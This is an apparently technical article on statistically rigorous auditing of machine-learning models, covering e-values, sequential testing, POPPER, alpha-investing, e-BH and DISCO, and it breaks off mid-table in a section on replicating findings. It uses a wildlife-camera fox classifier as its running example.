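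A model can pass an audit because the auditor is weak. An auditor that looks only at clear summer photos will pass the fox classifier however badly it does in snow. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a planted failure. Zhou and colleagues call these results mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but warn against treating them as evidence of robustness.

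### Four ways to place the bets

Zhou and colleagues compare four e-processes for the model's null:

- **LR** uses a fixed likelihood ratio, as in the snow example.
- **LR-UI** re-estimates the failing accuracy from earlier results before each bet, so the tester doesn't have to guess it at the start.
- **SR-LR** divides the starting money among bets that begin at different times.
- **SR-LR-UI** combines different starting times with estimated bets.

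Starting bets at different times helps an auditor that needs a while to find the right group. If the first 24 photos come from harmless groups and the classifier gets them all right, the evidence in the snow example falls to 0.0024 and must then grow about 8,300-fold to reach 20. If the tester had reserved a fiftieth of the money for a bet starting at photo 25, that bet would need to grow only 1,000-fold.

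The main experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers and a target accuracy of 85%. In three versions, the researchers planted a failure in chemistry. Chemistry accuracy was 25–40% in the first, 50–75% in the second and 60–77% in the third, varying with the question's education level. In a fourth version, chemistry accuracy was 92–96% and no group fell below the target. The adaptive auditor used each question's text to predict whether the model would get it wrong. It could request up to 250 labels and ran 100 times per setting.

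SR-LR-UI detected the planted failures more often than the other adaptive methods, and adaptive auditors did much better than fixed sampling plans. An auditor that already knew the failure's location needed only about 15 to 25 labels. None of the methods reported a failure in the fourth version, but this was an easy test of the 5% limit because the chemistry accuracy was so far above the target.

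The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted 28 kinds of social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories and was below the 83% target in 11 of them. SR-LR-UI again had the highest power among the adaptive methods. The auditor had no access to the categories' accuracies but came to sample the less accurate ones more often (the rank correlation between sampling frequency and accuracy was −0.84). Each category makes up 3.6% of the data, less than the 5% minimum, so the failing group behind a rejection has to span more than one category.

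The experiment closest to the fox audit used an image classifier and 11,788 photos of 200 bird species. It showed similar trends, but the researchers again simulated the errors, assigning the lowest accuracy to 18 species of black birds. The experiment therefore tests the statistics but not the search for a classifier's real faults.

The framework counts any large enough set of inputs as a group, even one that nobody could describe. For example, half of the photos that the fox classifier misreads form a group that makes up 5% of the archive, and the classifier's accuracy on that group is zero. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same photo and each photo has one correct label, the model's null is false almost by definition. With a 90% target and a 5% minimum, it could be true only if the overall error rate were 0.5% or less. The simulations avoid this problem by drawing each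 result at random according to the accuracy of its category. In a real audit, rejecting the null mainly shows that the auditor could predict errors well enough to win its bets. An auditor who wants to show more should restrict the groups to conditions that people can state and recognise.

An auditor that generates its own test cases samples from its generator rather than from the photos the cameras will take. Zhou and colleagues point out that a failing group found this way may be rarer in real use than the minimum share, and that a finding of no failing groups applies only to the generator's version of the data.

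### Testing a broad hypothesis through its implications

Some hypotheses don't name a specific slice. Suppose the proposer writes that the fox classifier "relies on contrast between the fox and its background". The group can't test this directly, but it can test consequences, such as whether the classifier makes more errors on red foxes among autumn leaves than on red foxes on green grass.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, automated this approach in a system called POPPER. They tested it on hypotheses in biology, economics and other sciences, not on classifiers. Each round has four steps:

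1. A language model reads the hypothesis, the results of earlier rounds and the column names of the available data, then proposes a consequence to test.
2. A second model judges whether the consequence really follows from the hypothesis, and POPPER discards weak proposals.
3. An agent writes and runs code for the test and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops when the product reaches 1/α or the rounds run out.

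The conversion formula is

e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

With κ = ½, this becomes e = 1 / (2√p). A p-value of 1 gives 0.5, so a useless test halves the evidence. A p-value of 0.05 gives only 2.2, and a single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20.

In one example, POPPER examined whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule. A test of physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which reduced the evidence to 0.5. A correlation between gene activity levels gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the evidence to 2.67. The third test produced no result. The fourth, a test of rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047, and the reported final value was 30.8, above the threshold of 10 for α = 0.1. This value matches the formula if POPPER counted the missing result as another p-value of 1.

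Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses. One, DiscoveryBench, is drawn from published research in six fields, and the other two concern genes that regulate immune signals. To measure how often POPPER confirms a false hypothesis, they shuffled columns of the data so that the hypotheses no longer held. The limit on the share of false hypotheses confirmed was 10%. They measured power on hypotheses with published or experimental support.

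| Method | False hypotheses confirmed: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74% | 80% | 65% |

Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, doesn't account for dependence between tests or for stopping early. POPPER's false positive rate on DiscoveryBench was slightly above 10%, but within the variation between runs.

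The large effect of the relevance check points to the weakest part of the guarantee, which is the proof's assumption that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test is true as well. Suppose contrast makes no difference to the fox classifier, but POPPER tests whether the classifier errs more at dusk than at noon. It may well err more at dusk because photos taken then are blurred. The smaller test would correctly find a difference, and POPPER would count it as evidence for a false hypothesis about contrast. More photos would make this worse, and no statistical correction would fix it, because the smaller test's null hypothesis is false even though the main one is true.

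A language model decides whether this assumption holds, and its judgement is imperfect. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and judged 77% to be strongly implied by the hypothesis, while the model judged 85% to be. In an analysis of 128 failed runs, 17% involved a test that did not follow from the hypothesis, and 36% involved a misread p-value. POPPER wrongly confirmed 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses when it used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, but 3% when it used OpenAI's o1. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the 10% limit still depends on their reasoning.

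The proof also requires each p-value to be valid given the data from earlier rounds. The proposer receives only column names and past results, so it can't choose tests based on unused data. But if two tests use the same records, the product of their e-values may not be a valid e-value. For the fox classifier, each consequence should therefore be tested on its own photos.

Even when both assumptions hold, POPPER limits the false-positive rate for one hypothesis at a time, so a list of 20 hypotheses still needs a correction for multiple testing. Huang and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni rule or a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, but tested neither.

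## Controlling false discoveries while the loop keeps proposing

The corrections for a fixed list work only if the conservation group writes down its 20 hypotheses before it sees any test result. In a running loop, the proposer may suggest "infrared photos" because a test showed a high error rate on night photos, and it may stop after 12 hypotheses or continue to 80. Nobody knows the final number at the start, and it depends partly on the results.

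Bonferroni and BH both need that number. If the group runs BH on whatever list it has so far, later tests can overturn earlier findings. BH at 10% reported five of the 20 conditions. Suppose the proposer then adds 20 more, all with p-values above 0.12. The threshold at each rank halves, and snow and fog drop out of the report although the evidence about them hasn't changed. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) argues that a system should never revoke a finding just because the user ran more tests.

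Splitting the data doesn't solve the problem either. The same paper considers a tester who reports a hypothesis only if it passes at 0.05 on both halves of the data. This lowers the chance of a false discovery to 0.25% per hypothesis, but with 25 hypotheses the chance of at least one is back up to 6%. In the paper's example, requiring both passes also reduces power from 99% to 76%.

The simplest rule that works for any number of tests halves the threshold each time. The first hypothesis needs a p-value below 0.05 / 2, the second below 0.05 / 4, and so on, so the thresholds never add up to more than 0.05. But by the tenth hypothesis, the p-value has to be below 0.00005.

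### A budget that discoveries replenish

Slice Finder, the system of Chung and colleagues, uses α-investing, a method that Foster and Stine introduced in 2008. The tester starts with a budget called α-wealth, for example 0.05, and chooses a threshold α_j for the next test. In the usual version of the rule:

- if the p-value is above α_j, the tester loses α_j / (1 − α_j)
- if it is at or below α_j, the tester reports a discovery and gains a fixed reward, for example 0.05

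The tester can't risk more than the remaining wealth, and testing ends when the wealth is gone. Every decision is final.

Suppose the group starts with a threshold of 0.005. The hypothesis about branches in front of the lens (p = 0.09) fails, which leaves a wealth of about 0.045. Night (p = 0.0021) and half-hidden animals (p = 0.0004) pass and raise the wealth to 0.145. The group can now test snow at 0.02, and it passes (p = 0.013).

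Slice Finder uses a more aggressive policy, called Best-foot-forward, which risks all the wealth on every test. With a wealth of 0.05, the first threshold is 0.05 / 1.05, or 0.048. A discovery raises the next threshold to 0.091, but under the usual rule a single non-significant result leaves no wealth for later tests. The policy therefore makes sense only if the real failures are tested first. Slice Finder tests slices with fewer conditions first, then larger slices, and breaks ties by effect size. Chung and colleagues expect the early slices in this order to be significant.

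α-investing controls the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. This can differ greatly from the ordinary FDR. Suppose half of all audits report one hypothesis, which is false, and the other half report 19, all of them correct. The marginal FDR is 0.5 / 10, or 5%. The ordinary FDR is 50%, because half of the audits produce a report that is entirely wrong.

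Chung and colleagues write the guarantee as E(V) / E(R) ≤ α, where V is the number of false discoveries and R is the total number of discoveries. This can't hold when every null hypothesis is true, because every discovery is then false and the ratio is 1. The usual definition avoids the problem by adding a constant, often 1, to E(R).

Chung and colleagues compared α-investing with Bonferroni and BH on their census data. α-investing was slightly more accurate than both at identifying slices, which they attribute to its aggressive spending on early slices. They contradict themselves about the false discovery rates, because they call Bonferroni conservative but also say that it has a high false discovery rate. A conservative rule should have a low rate and miss more real failures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which method makes fewer false discoveries. They consider it more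 important that, of the three, only α-investing works when the number of tests isn't fixed in advance.

### When a language model chooses the order

A language model usually has no slice sizes by which to sort the conditions it proposes. It will probably list the most obvious ones first, and these may be real failures or merely familiar ideas. If the first condition turns out to be harmless, Best-foot-forward will usually end the audit after that one test. A group using α-investing with a language model should therefore risk only a small part of its α-wealth on each test.

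The proposer may use earlier results to choose the next hypothesis, as long as the next test uses new photos. The proof requires that a harmless hypothesis has at most an α_j chance of passing, whatever happened in earlier tests. Reusing photos breaks this condition.

Another reason to merge duplicates first is that each one can earn a reward. If the proposer words the snow failure in five ways and each version passes on its own photos, the wealth grows from 0.05 to 0.30. The group could then test a harmless condition at a threshold of 0.23.

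α-investing also treats each test as complete. If snow narrowly misses its threshold, the group can't simply add next winter's photos to the old ones and look again. E-values, the measures of evidence from the betting game, make this possible.

### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced e-BH, a version of BH that takes e-values instead of p-values. With K hypotheses and an FDR limit of α, it works as follows:

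1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K / (k × α).
3. Report that hypothesis and all those with larger e-values.

With 20 hypotheses and a limit of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, two discoveries need at least 100 each, and five need at least 40 each.

e-BH controls the FDR however the e-values depend on each other. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) outlines the short proof. Suppose e-BH reports k hypotheses. Each false one adds 1/k to the false share, and its e-value is at least K / (k × α), so 1/k is at most α/K times its e-value. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all true null hypotheses. There are at most K of these, each with an expected value of at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α. The proof only adds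 expected values, which is valid under any dependence.

BH needs the BY correction for the same protection. e-BH also makes it easier to remove duplicates after testing. Ramdas and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if the tester picks any set of S hypotheses whose e-values all exceed K / (S × α). If e-BH reports five conditions and three are versions of a fourth, the group can keep just two, provided both have e-values above 100, the threshold here for S = 2. The equivalent rule for p-values is not valid.

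### What fresh batches add

The fox group can convert its p-values with the formula from POPPER, using κ = ½:

E = 0.5 / √p

The best p-value, 0.0004, converts to an e-value of 25. Reporting a single discovery requires an e-value of 200, and the smaller e-values are far below the lower thresholds for reporting more, so e-BH reports nothing. BH reported five conditions from the same data. To reach 200 in one batch, a condition would need a p-value of about 0.000006, whereas BH's threshold at rank 1 is 0.005. Wang and Ramdas also describe a "boosted" version, which multiplies e-values by a factor when their distribution under the null hypothesis is known. For this conversion the factor is at least 4.5, but multiplying by 4.5 would raise the best e-value only to about 112.

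Wang and Ramdas warn that e-BH is typically no more powerful than BH if the e-values come from p-values. The advantage of e-BH here is that the group can keep collecting data. The table shows what would happen if every new batch of photos gave the same p-values as the first.

| Condition | One batch | Two batches | Three batches | Bar at this rank, 20 hypotheses | Bar at this rank, 100 hypotheses |
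|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal half hidden by grass | 25 | 625 | 15,625 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Night | 10.9 | 119 | 1,299 | 100 | 500 |
| Rain on the lens | 6.3 | 40 | 250 | 67 | 333 |
| Snow | 4.4 | 19 | 84 | 50 | 250 |
| Fog | 3.5 | 12 | 41 | 40 | 200 |
| Distant animal | 2.7 | 7 | 20 | 33 | 167 |

With 20 hypotheses, e-BH reports two conditions after two batches and five after three. BH reported the same five from one batch, so the group needed three times as many photos to get the flexibility of e-BH. In practice it would probably need even more, because the smallest p-values in the first batch are partly luck and later batches will tend to give weaker evidence.

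The last column shows the effect of not knowing the number of hypotheses in advance. Suppose the group allowed for 100 in case the proposer kept generating new ones, but tested only 20. e-BH then assigns the 80 untested hypotheses an e-value of zero. The e-value needed for a single discovery rises from 200 to 1,000, so no conditions pass after two batches and only two pass after three.

The group can't set K to 20 after the fact, because the number of hypotheses tested may depend on the e-values. Consider a loop that tests harmless hypotheses one at a time, runs e-BH after each with K set to the number tested so far, and stops at the first discovery. To count as a discovery, the first hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 10, the second needs 20 and the third 30. A harmless hypothesis can reach these values with probabilities of up to 10%, 5% and 3.3%. If the tests are independent, a loop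 that tries up to 20 hypotheses could make a false discovery in as many as 31% of audits. If K were fixed at 20 in advance, the limit would be 10%.

### DISCO

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed DISCO to use the number of hypotheses actually tested without losing control of the FDR. The name stands for "Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes". They built it to find patterns in the behaviour of generative models, which they call targets. A query is one prompt sent to the target. The tester sets a total number of queries, and DISCO spends them in batches:

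1. **Choose a hypothesis.** A language model, the selector, either returns to an earlier hypothesis or writes a new one.
2. **Fix the test.** The first time a hypothesis comes up, another agent chooses the statistical test and the baseline. Later batches use the same ones.
3. **Write fresh queries.** A separate call to the language model writes a batch of prompts. It receives the hypothesis and a list of earlier prompts to avoid, but no results.
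4. **Update the evidence.** The target answers, an automatic rater judges the answers, and the test gives a p-value. DISCO converts this into an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's e-process.
5. **Freeze if necessary.** DISCO stops testing a hypothesis when its e-process reaches a set level or it has used its maximum number of batches. In the main experiments, these limits were 50 and three. DISCO also abandoned hypotheses whose e-process fell below 0.99.
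6. **Report.** When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH with the number of hypotheses it actually tested.

The selector starts each round with an empty conversation history. It receives a table of earlier hypotheses that gives their wording, the number of batches and a coarse grade of evidence (weak, moderate or strong). If the snow hypothesis has an e-value of 4.4 after its first batch, the table shows only the grade "moderate", which it would also show for an e-value of 40. The selector's input never includes the target's answers.

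This restriction allows DISCO to use the final number of hypotheses. The exact e-value of a harmless hypothesis can influence later choices only through its grades, so once these grades are known, the exact value gives no further information about how many hypotheses the selector went on to propose. A simulation can then calculate the average e-value of a harmless hypothesis with those grades, and the proof uses this average in place of the usual limit of 1.

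### Four assumptions

The guarantees rest on four assumptions:

- **Freezing.** The tester sets the freezing limits in advance, and DISCO never tests a frozen hypothesis again.
- **Coarse grades.** The tester also sets the boundaries between the grades in advance, and the selector learns about the target's outputs only through them.
- **Known p-values.** If a null hypothesis is true, its p-values follow a known distribution, usually one in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
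- **Memoryless sampling.** The target's answer depends only on the current query, not on earlier queries or answers. A fixed model that treats every query separately meets this condition.

Tests based on counts need an adjustment to meet the third assumption, because 30 right-or-wrong answers can produce only 31 different p-values. Madras and colleagues add a random amount to smooth out the jumps between these values. A null hypothesis that the error rate is "no higher than 10%" includes rates below 10%, which produce larger p-values than the assumption specifies. This should do little harm, since larger p-values make large e-values rarer. Madras and colleagues also derive a limit on the FDR that needs only ordinary valid p-values, but it is very loose. With at most 20 hypotheses, a freezing level of 50 and an FDR target of 10%, it guarantees only that the FDR is below 50%.

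### A guarantee before the run and one after it

The pre-hoc guarantee holds before the run begins:

FDR ≤ α × E_A + K_max × P_H

K_max is the largest number of hypotheses the run could test. P_H is the chance that a harmless hypothesis reaches the freezing level within its allowed batches. E_A is the average e-value of a harmless hypothesis that stays below that level, taken at the number of batches where this average is highest. The tester can estimate P_H and E_A by simulation, then lower the α used in e-BH until the whole expression is at most 10%.

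With κ = ½, a freezing level of 50 and three batches, P_H is about 0.07% and E_A is 0.99. If the fox group allows for 100 hypotheses, the second term is nearly 7%, and e-BH has to run at about 3.3%. With the e-values from the table, DISCO would then report only one condition, half-hidden animals. It would stop testing night photos at 119, before there was enough evidence to report them at the 3.3% level. A freezing level of 200 would work better, because P_H would fall to 0.006%, e-BH could run at 9.4%, and DISCO would report four conditions.

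The post-hoc guarantee uses the record of the completed run. It treats every hypothesis that reached the freezing level as a real pattern and counts only the others as possible false discoveries. In the fox example with a freezing level of 50, half-hidden animals, night, rain and snow reach that level, and the other 16 conditions do not. This allows e-BH to run at about 12.6%, and it reports all five conditions, including fog.

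This guarantee fails if a harmless hypothesis reaches the freezing level. The chance of this is at most P_H times the average number of hypotheses tested per run, or about 1.4% for 20 hypotheses in the fox example. In the experiments of Madras and colleagues, it averaged 4.1% on text tasks and 2.3% on image tasks, with a maximum of 6.1%. Including these failures raises a nominal limit of 10% to an overall limit of about 13%.

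In another version of DISCO, the selector sees the exact e-values and the target's answers. The post-hoc calculation then has to use the actual e-value of every hypothesis below the freezing level, and one large value can ruin it. In the fox example, fog's 41 alone would push the level for e-BH below 5%. In the experiments, this version also averaged fewer verified findings per run on text tasks, 5.3 compared with 8.9 for the version with three grades. On image tasks the two were about equal.

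### Results on generative models

Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on two text tasks and three image tasks, all with generative models. In one text task, the proposer searched for dishes for which the target wrote longer recipes in French than in English. In an image task, it searched for prompts that produced an unusual share of cats of a certain colour. Each run used 400 to 900 queries. A finding counted as verified if it recurred on 100 fresh queries.

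They first measured five methods without statistical correction. On the text tasks, the average FDR ranged from 0.27 to 0.93. The lowest rate came from an agent that chose its queries adaptively and kept a log of every answer, and the highest came from asking the target to describe its own behaviour. On the image tasks, the averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.67.

They then spent half of each method's queries on proposing hypotheses and the other half on testing them with e-BH at 10%. On text, the average FDR fell to 0.02 or less for every method. The number of true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average across all tasks. Some of this loss must come from searching with only half the queries. The size of the loss varied widely. On text, a method that wrote adversarial queries lost about a sixth of its verified findings, while one that spread queries evenly over fixed categories lost three quarters.

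On some image tasks, the corrected methods still exceeded the 0.10 target. In the search for prompts that produced mostly right-handed people, four of the five methods had an estimated FDR between 0.17 and 0.29. Madras and colleagues suspect that these methods' prompts allowed hypotheses too vague to test the same way twice. The e-BH procedure can't correct for this because it assumes that each e-value measures the reported hypothesis.

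BUW-EBH came closest to DISCO. It also lets the proposer return to earlier hypotheses, but it sets K in advance to the largest number the queries could cover.

| Method | Verified findings, text | Estimated FDR, text | Verified findings, images | Estimated FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0.00 | 6.9 | 0.01 |
| BUW-EBH | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| Single-hypothesis control | 7.9 | 0.01 | 5.9 | 0.01 |

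DISCO's advantage was small or absent in some settings. In a task about completing symmetrical patterns, it averaged 1.05 verified findings, compared with 1.00 for BUW-EBH. The image generator's batches in that task had 50 queries, so one run could test at most eight hypotheses.

Single-hypothesis control reports a hypothesis as soon as its e-process reaches 10, which limits the chance of falsely reporting a harmless hypothesis to 10%. It makes no correction for the number of hypotheses, yet it did about as well as DISCO. One likely reason is that the chance of a false report is usually well below the 10% limit. With κ = ½ and three batches, a harmless hypothesis has about a 1% chance of reaching 10, so 16 harmless conditions would produce 0.16 false discoveries on average. Another reason may be that the proposers suggested many real patterns.

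The method's FDR exceeded the target in a simulation where real patterns were sparse and the researchers tuned every method to find as many as possible. DISCO and BUW-EBH kept their FDR below the target. Most hypotheses about a good classifier may well be wrong, and an auditor who expects this shouldn't count on the favourable result from the generative models.

### From prompts to labelled photos

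For a classifier, a query is a labelled example, and the outcome is whether the classifier gets it right. Each batch of new snow photos gives one p-value against the 10% baseline.

Batch size matters a great deal. The table assumes batches of 30 photos, each with exactly the number of errors expected from the true error rate.

| True error rate in the slice | Errors in 30 photos | p-value | E-value per batch | Batches needed to reach 50 |
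|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 0.073 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 0.0020 | 11 | 2 |
| 40% | 12 | 0.000015 | 128 | 1 |

With a limit of three batches, DISCO would probably miss a condition that doubles the error rate. Batches of 100 photos would suit the fox group better. A slice with 20 errors in 100 photos gets an e-value of about 11, and two such batches together give about 126.

If the group compares every batch of snow photos with the same 400 photos without snow, and the classifier happens to do unusually well on those 400, every p-value will be too small. Multiplying the e-values then counts the same luck several times. The group can avoid this by stating a fixed baseline in advance or drawing new comparison photos for each batch.

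An image generator can produce as many batches as the group wants, so using one comes closest to the setting DISCO was built for. The group still needs new scene descriptions for each batch, a matched control, and a later check on real photos.

### What a small pool of real photos breaks

Suppose the group has 2,000 labelled photos from its cameras and expects no more until next winter. About 100 of them show snow. That is enough for one batch, which gave snow an e-value of 4.4, but not for a second batch that could raise it. The group runs out of photos first for the rarest conditions, where a loop might be most useful.

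Overlapping conditions cause a less obvious problem. Suppose snow is harmless but reaches an e-value of 25 by luck. After feedback that the evidence looks promising, the proposer suggests "white background", which fits mostly the same photos. The new hypothesis will probably get a large e-value too. e-BH allows any dependence between valid e-values, but this e-value is not valid, because the proposer chose the hypothesis using information about the photos that test it. Coarse grades leak less information, but the choice of hypothesis still depends on those photos.

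A reworded hypothesis must also start again with an e-value of 1 and new photos. Madras and colleagues leave reused data and modified hypotheses as open questions. They distinguish their setting, where the limit is the number of queries, from one where the analyst keeps reusing a fixed dataset.

The group could use each photo to test only one hypothesis. In batches of 100, its 2,000 photos would be enough to test 20 hypotheses with one batch each, or six with three batches each. For most conditions, one batch is too little data for e-BH, and six hypotheses are hardly enough to justify a loop.

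It would be better to run the loop on generated images and the discovery set, where the proposer can revise its ideas any number of times, and then to stop the loop, fix a final list, and test that list once on the untouched photos with BH.

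## Measuring how often the loop is wrong

BH limits the false discovery rate only if its p-values are valid. A leak between the discovery and confirmation sets, a biased matcher, or a bug in the code can make them invalid. The conservation group can look for such faults by running the whole loop in cases where it knows the answer. It can shuffle the errors so there is nothing to find, or plant a failure and see whether the loop finds it. It can also retest each reported finding on new photos.

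### Shuffling the errors

The group shuffles the record of which photos the classifier misread, separately within the discovery set and the confirmation set, and keeps the photos and their conditions as they are. If the cameras take photos in bursts, it shuffles whole visits. As with the max-T rule, only chance then connects any condition with the errors.

The group then runs the whole loop on the shuffled record, from the proposer's first prompt to the final correction. Any hypothesis the loop confirms there is false, so the share of such runs that confirm at least one hypothesis is both the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate (FDR).

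A loop that generates its own images has no complete record to shuffle, so the group can instead replace the classifier with a program that gives a wrong answer on a random 10% of images, whatever they show.

Repantis and colleagues ran 50,000 shuffles for each of their three audits. They compared JANUS, their decoy-based procedure, with BH at 10%. Both used JANUS's check for a 10-point difference on held-out examples. The table gives the share of runs with at least one false result.

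| Audit | Conditions | BH, selected | BH, confirmed | JANUS, selected | JANUS, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 10 | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

With BH, roughly a quarter of the runs that selected a false condition also confirmed one. The held-out check therefore helps a good deal, but it only requires a minimum difference, and chance often produces a difference of 10 points in sets of 60 to 80 examples.

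The high JANUS figures for LongBench v2 come partly from using only 100 decoys for 41 conditions. In a separate set of 50,000 runs, the share with a false confirmation fell from 16.8% with 41 decoys to 8.4% with 100, 5.2% with 200 and 3.7% with 1,000. With 1,000 decoys, it was still more than twice the rate for BH.

These runs took little compute because the list of conditions stayed fixed and no language model took part. They test the statistics, but not a proposer that reads the errors and reacts to test results. The fox group has to include its proposer in each run, so it can do far fewer. If 20 shuffled runs produce no report, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 60 runs without a report to bring that upper limit down to 5%.

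If 12 of 60 runs report something when the group set its limit at 10%, chance is an unlikely explanation. The proposer may have seen confirmation results, near copies of a photo may have ended up in both sets, or the correction may have left out hypotheses that the group tested and dropped. The group can fix one suspected fault at a time and repeat the runs. It should also repeat them whenever it changes a setting. Huang and colleagues did this for POPPER when they varied the error limit and the maximum number of tests. False positives stayed under control, and allowing more tests raised the power.

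A good result on shuffled errors doesn't show that the matcher is accurate. In the earlier example, the matcher mistook overexposed photos for snow, which created a false 11-point difference. Shuffling breaks the link between overexposure and errors, so the false difference disappears in the shuffled runs but remains in the real audit. Shuffling also hides the false difference created by a generator that draws foxes badly in snow.

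The rate also applies only when none of the hypotheses are true. In a real audit, some may be true, and the share of reports that are false can be higher or lower than in the shuffled runs. The runs also do not show which of the group's five findings, if any, are false.

### Planting a failure

A loop that never reports a failure would score perfectly on shuffled errors, so that test can't measure how often the loop misses real failures. To measure this, the group can plant a failure of known size and count how often the loop confirms it.

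It's best to start from a shuffled record, so that the planted failure is the only real one. To raise the error rate on snow from 10% to 20%, the group randomly selects one in nine of the correctly classified snow photos and marks them as misclassified. People should decide which photos show snow. If the matcher decided, its mistakes would define the planted failure, and the test couldn't detect those mistakes.

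The group should record which step went wrong in each failed run. Suppose the proposer suggests snow in 24 of 40 runs, and the verifier confirms it in 12 of those. The loop then finds the failure in 30% of runs. More photos might help in the 12 runs where the verifier did not confirm snow, but not in the 16 where the proposer never suggested it.

Chung and colleagues used planted failures to test Slice Finder. They picked slices at random and flipped the correct labels of the examples in them with 50% probability, so a two-label classifier did no better than chance there. They did this on artificial data that the model could otherwise classify perfectly, and on the census data. Slice Finder's accuracy was lower on the census data, partly because the model already had real weaknesses there, and the researchers had to count those as wrong answers when Slice Finder reported them. Starting from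 a shuffled record avoids this problem. They also treated every slice as statistically significant, so the results measure only the search, not the power of the test.

The later *Domino* (2022) generates datasets with weak slices of adjustable strength, for instance by setting the correlation between the class label and another attribute. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores methods on planted slices with a measure called Precision@10. For each discovered slice, it takes the ten examples most likely to belong to that slice and calculates what share of them belong to a planted slice. It keeps the highest share for each planted slice and averages the results, so returning 50 false slices along with the right one doesn't lower a method's score. An auditor who uses this measure therefore also needs to count the false reports.

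Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with the same numbers of examples, conditions and decoys as their real ones. In each simulation, one condition raised the error rate by a set amount from 40%, and the others had no effect. Each condition applied to about half of the examples. The table shows how often JANUS confirmed the condition that had an effect, in 10,000 runs per setting.

| Audit imitated | Examples | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Difference confirmed in about 80% of runs |
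|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 160 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

An audit of this size that reports nothing is therefore almost no evidence that the model is free of moderate weaknesses. In the MuSiQue setting, JANUS confirms nothing in about 97% of runs when there is no pattern and in about 90% when one condition adds 15 points. If we gave such a condition a 50% chance beforehand, a run that confirms nothing would lower that only to about 48%. Such a run is evidence against a very large difference in one of the listed conditions, since JANUS would usually have confirmed it.

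Repantis and colleagues also give a formula for planning the held-out set. If p₀ is the error rate outside the slice, δ the true difference, c the minimum difference required and π the share of examples in the slice, the number of held-out examples needed is about

n = z² / (δ − c)² × [(p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ) / π + p₀(1 − p₀) / (1 − π)]

For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.842. With their 40% error rate, a 10-point minimum and a true difference of 15 points, the formula gives about 280 examples, but their audits held out only 60 to 80. For a classifier that errs on 10% of photos, the formula gives about 160 if half the photos show snow and about 1,090 if only 5% do. These numbers cover only the held-out check, so the whole audit needs more. If the true difference is below the 10-point minimum, collecting more photos makes confirmation less likely, because the measured difference tends to be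 closer to the true one.

Planted failures may also be easier to find than real ones. "Snow on the ground" is easy to name and recognise, while a real fault might depend on the angle of a fox's head. The simulations assumed that the right condition was already on the list and that the conditions were independent, whereas snow and winter are correlated. The group should plant several failures, including some rare ones and some that a proposer is unlikely to guess.

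### Repeating each finding

Tests with shuffled and planted errors measure how the loop performs under artificial conditions. The group can estimate how many of the loop's actual findings are false by testing each one again on new examples.

The examples have to be new. Repantis and colleagues divided their existing results into selection and held-out sets in 200 different ways. JANUS confirmed the strongest of the controlled audit's six patterns in all 200 splits, but another of the six in only 132. Repeated splitting shows how much a finding depends on the split, but every split reuses the same answers to the same questions, so a chance excess of errors among them can appear in many splits.

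Madras and colleagues tested each finding about their generative models with 100 fresh queries. They gave a new session of the language model only the wording of the hypothesis, with instructions to look for cases that might disprove it as well as ones that might support it. The model wrote the queries and ran one test, which gave a replication p-value. They then estimated the share of false findings in two ways.

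The simpler estimate is the share of findings with a replication p-value above 0.05. It treats every failed replication as a false finding.

Their main estimate is the Storey estimator. It uses the fact that if a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About half of the false findings should therefore have replication p-values above 0.5. Real failures rarely produce such large p-values, so doubling the number above 0.5 estimates the number of false findings. With R findings and a cut-off λ, the formula is

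estimated false share = (number of p-values above λ) / (R × (1 − λ))

Suppose the group has collected 50 findings from several audits, and 4 have replication p-values above 0.5. The estimated share of false findings is 4 / (50 × 0.5) = 16%, or 8 of the 50. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) gives a more cautious version that adds 1 to the count of 4, raising the estimate to 20%.

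The two estimates can differ greatly when the replications have low power. Suppose 8 of the 50 findings are false and 42 are real. The table shows the estimate each method would give on average.

| Power of each replication | Real findings that fail at 0.05 | Share failing at 0.05 | Storey estimate |
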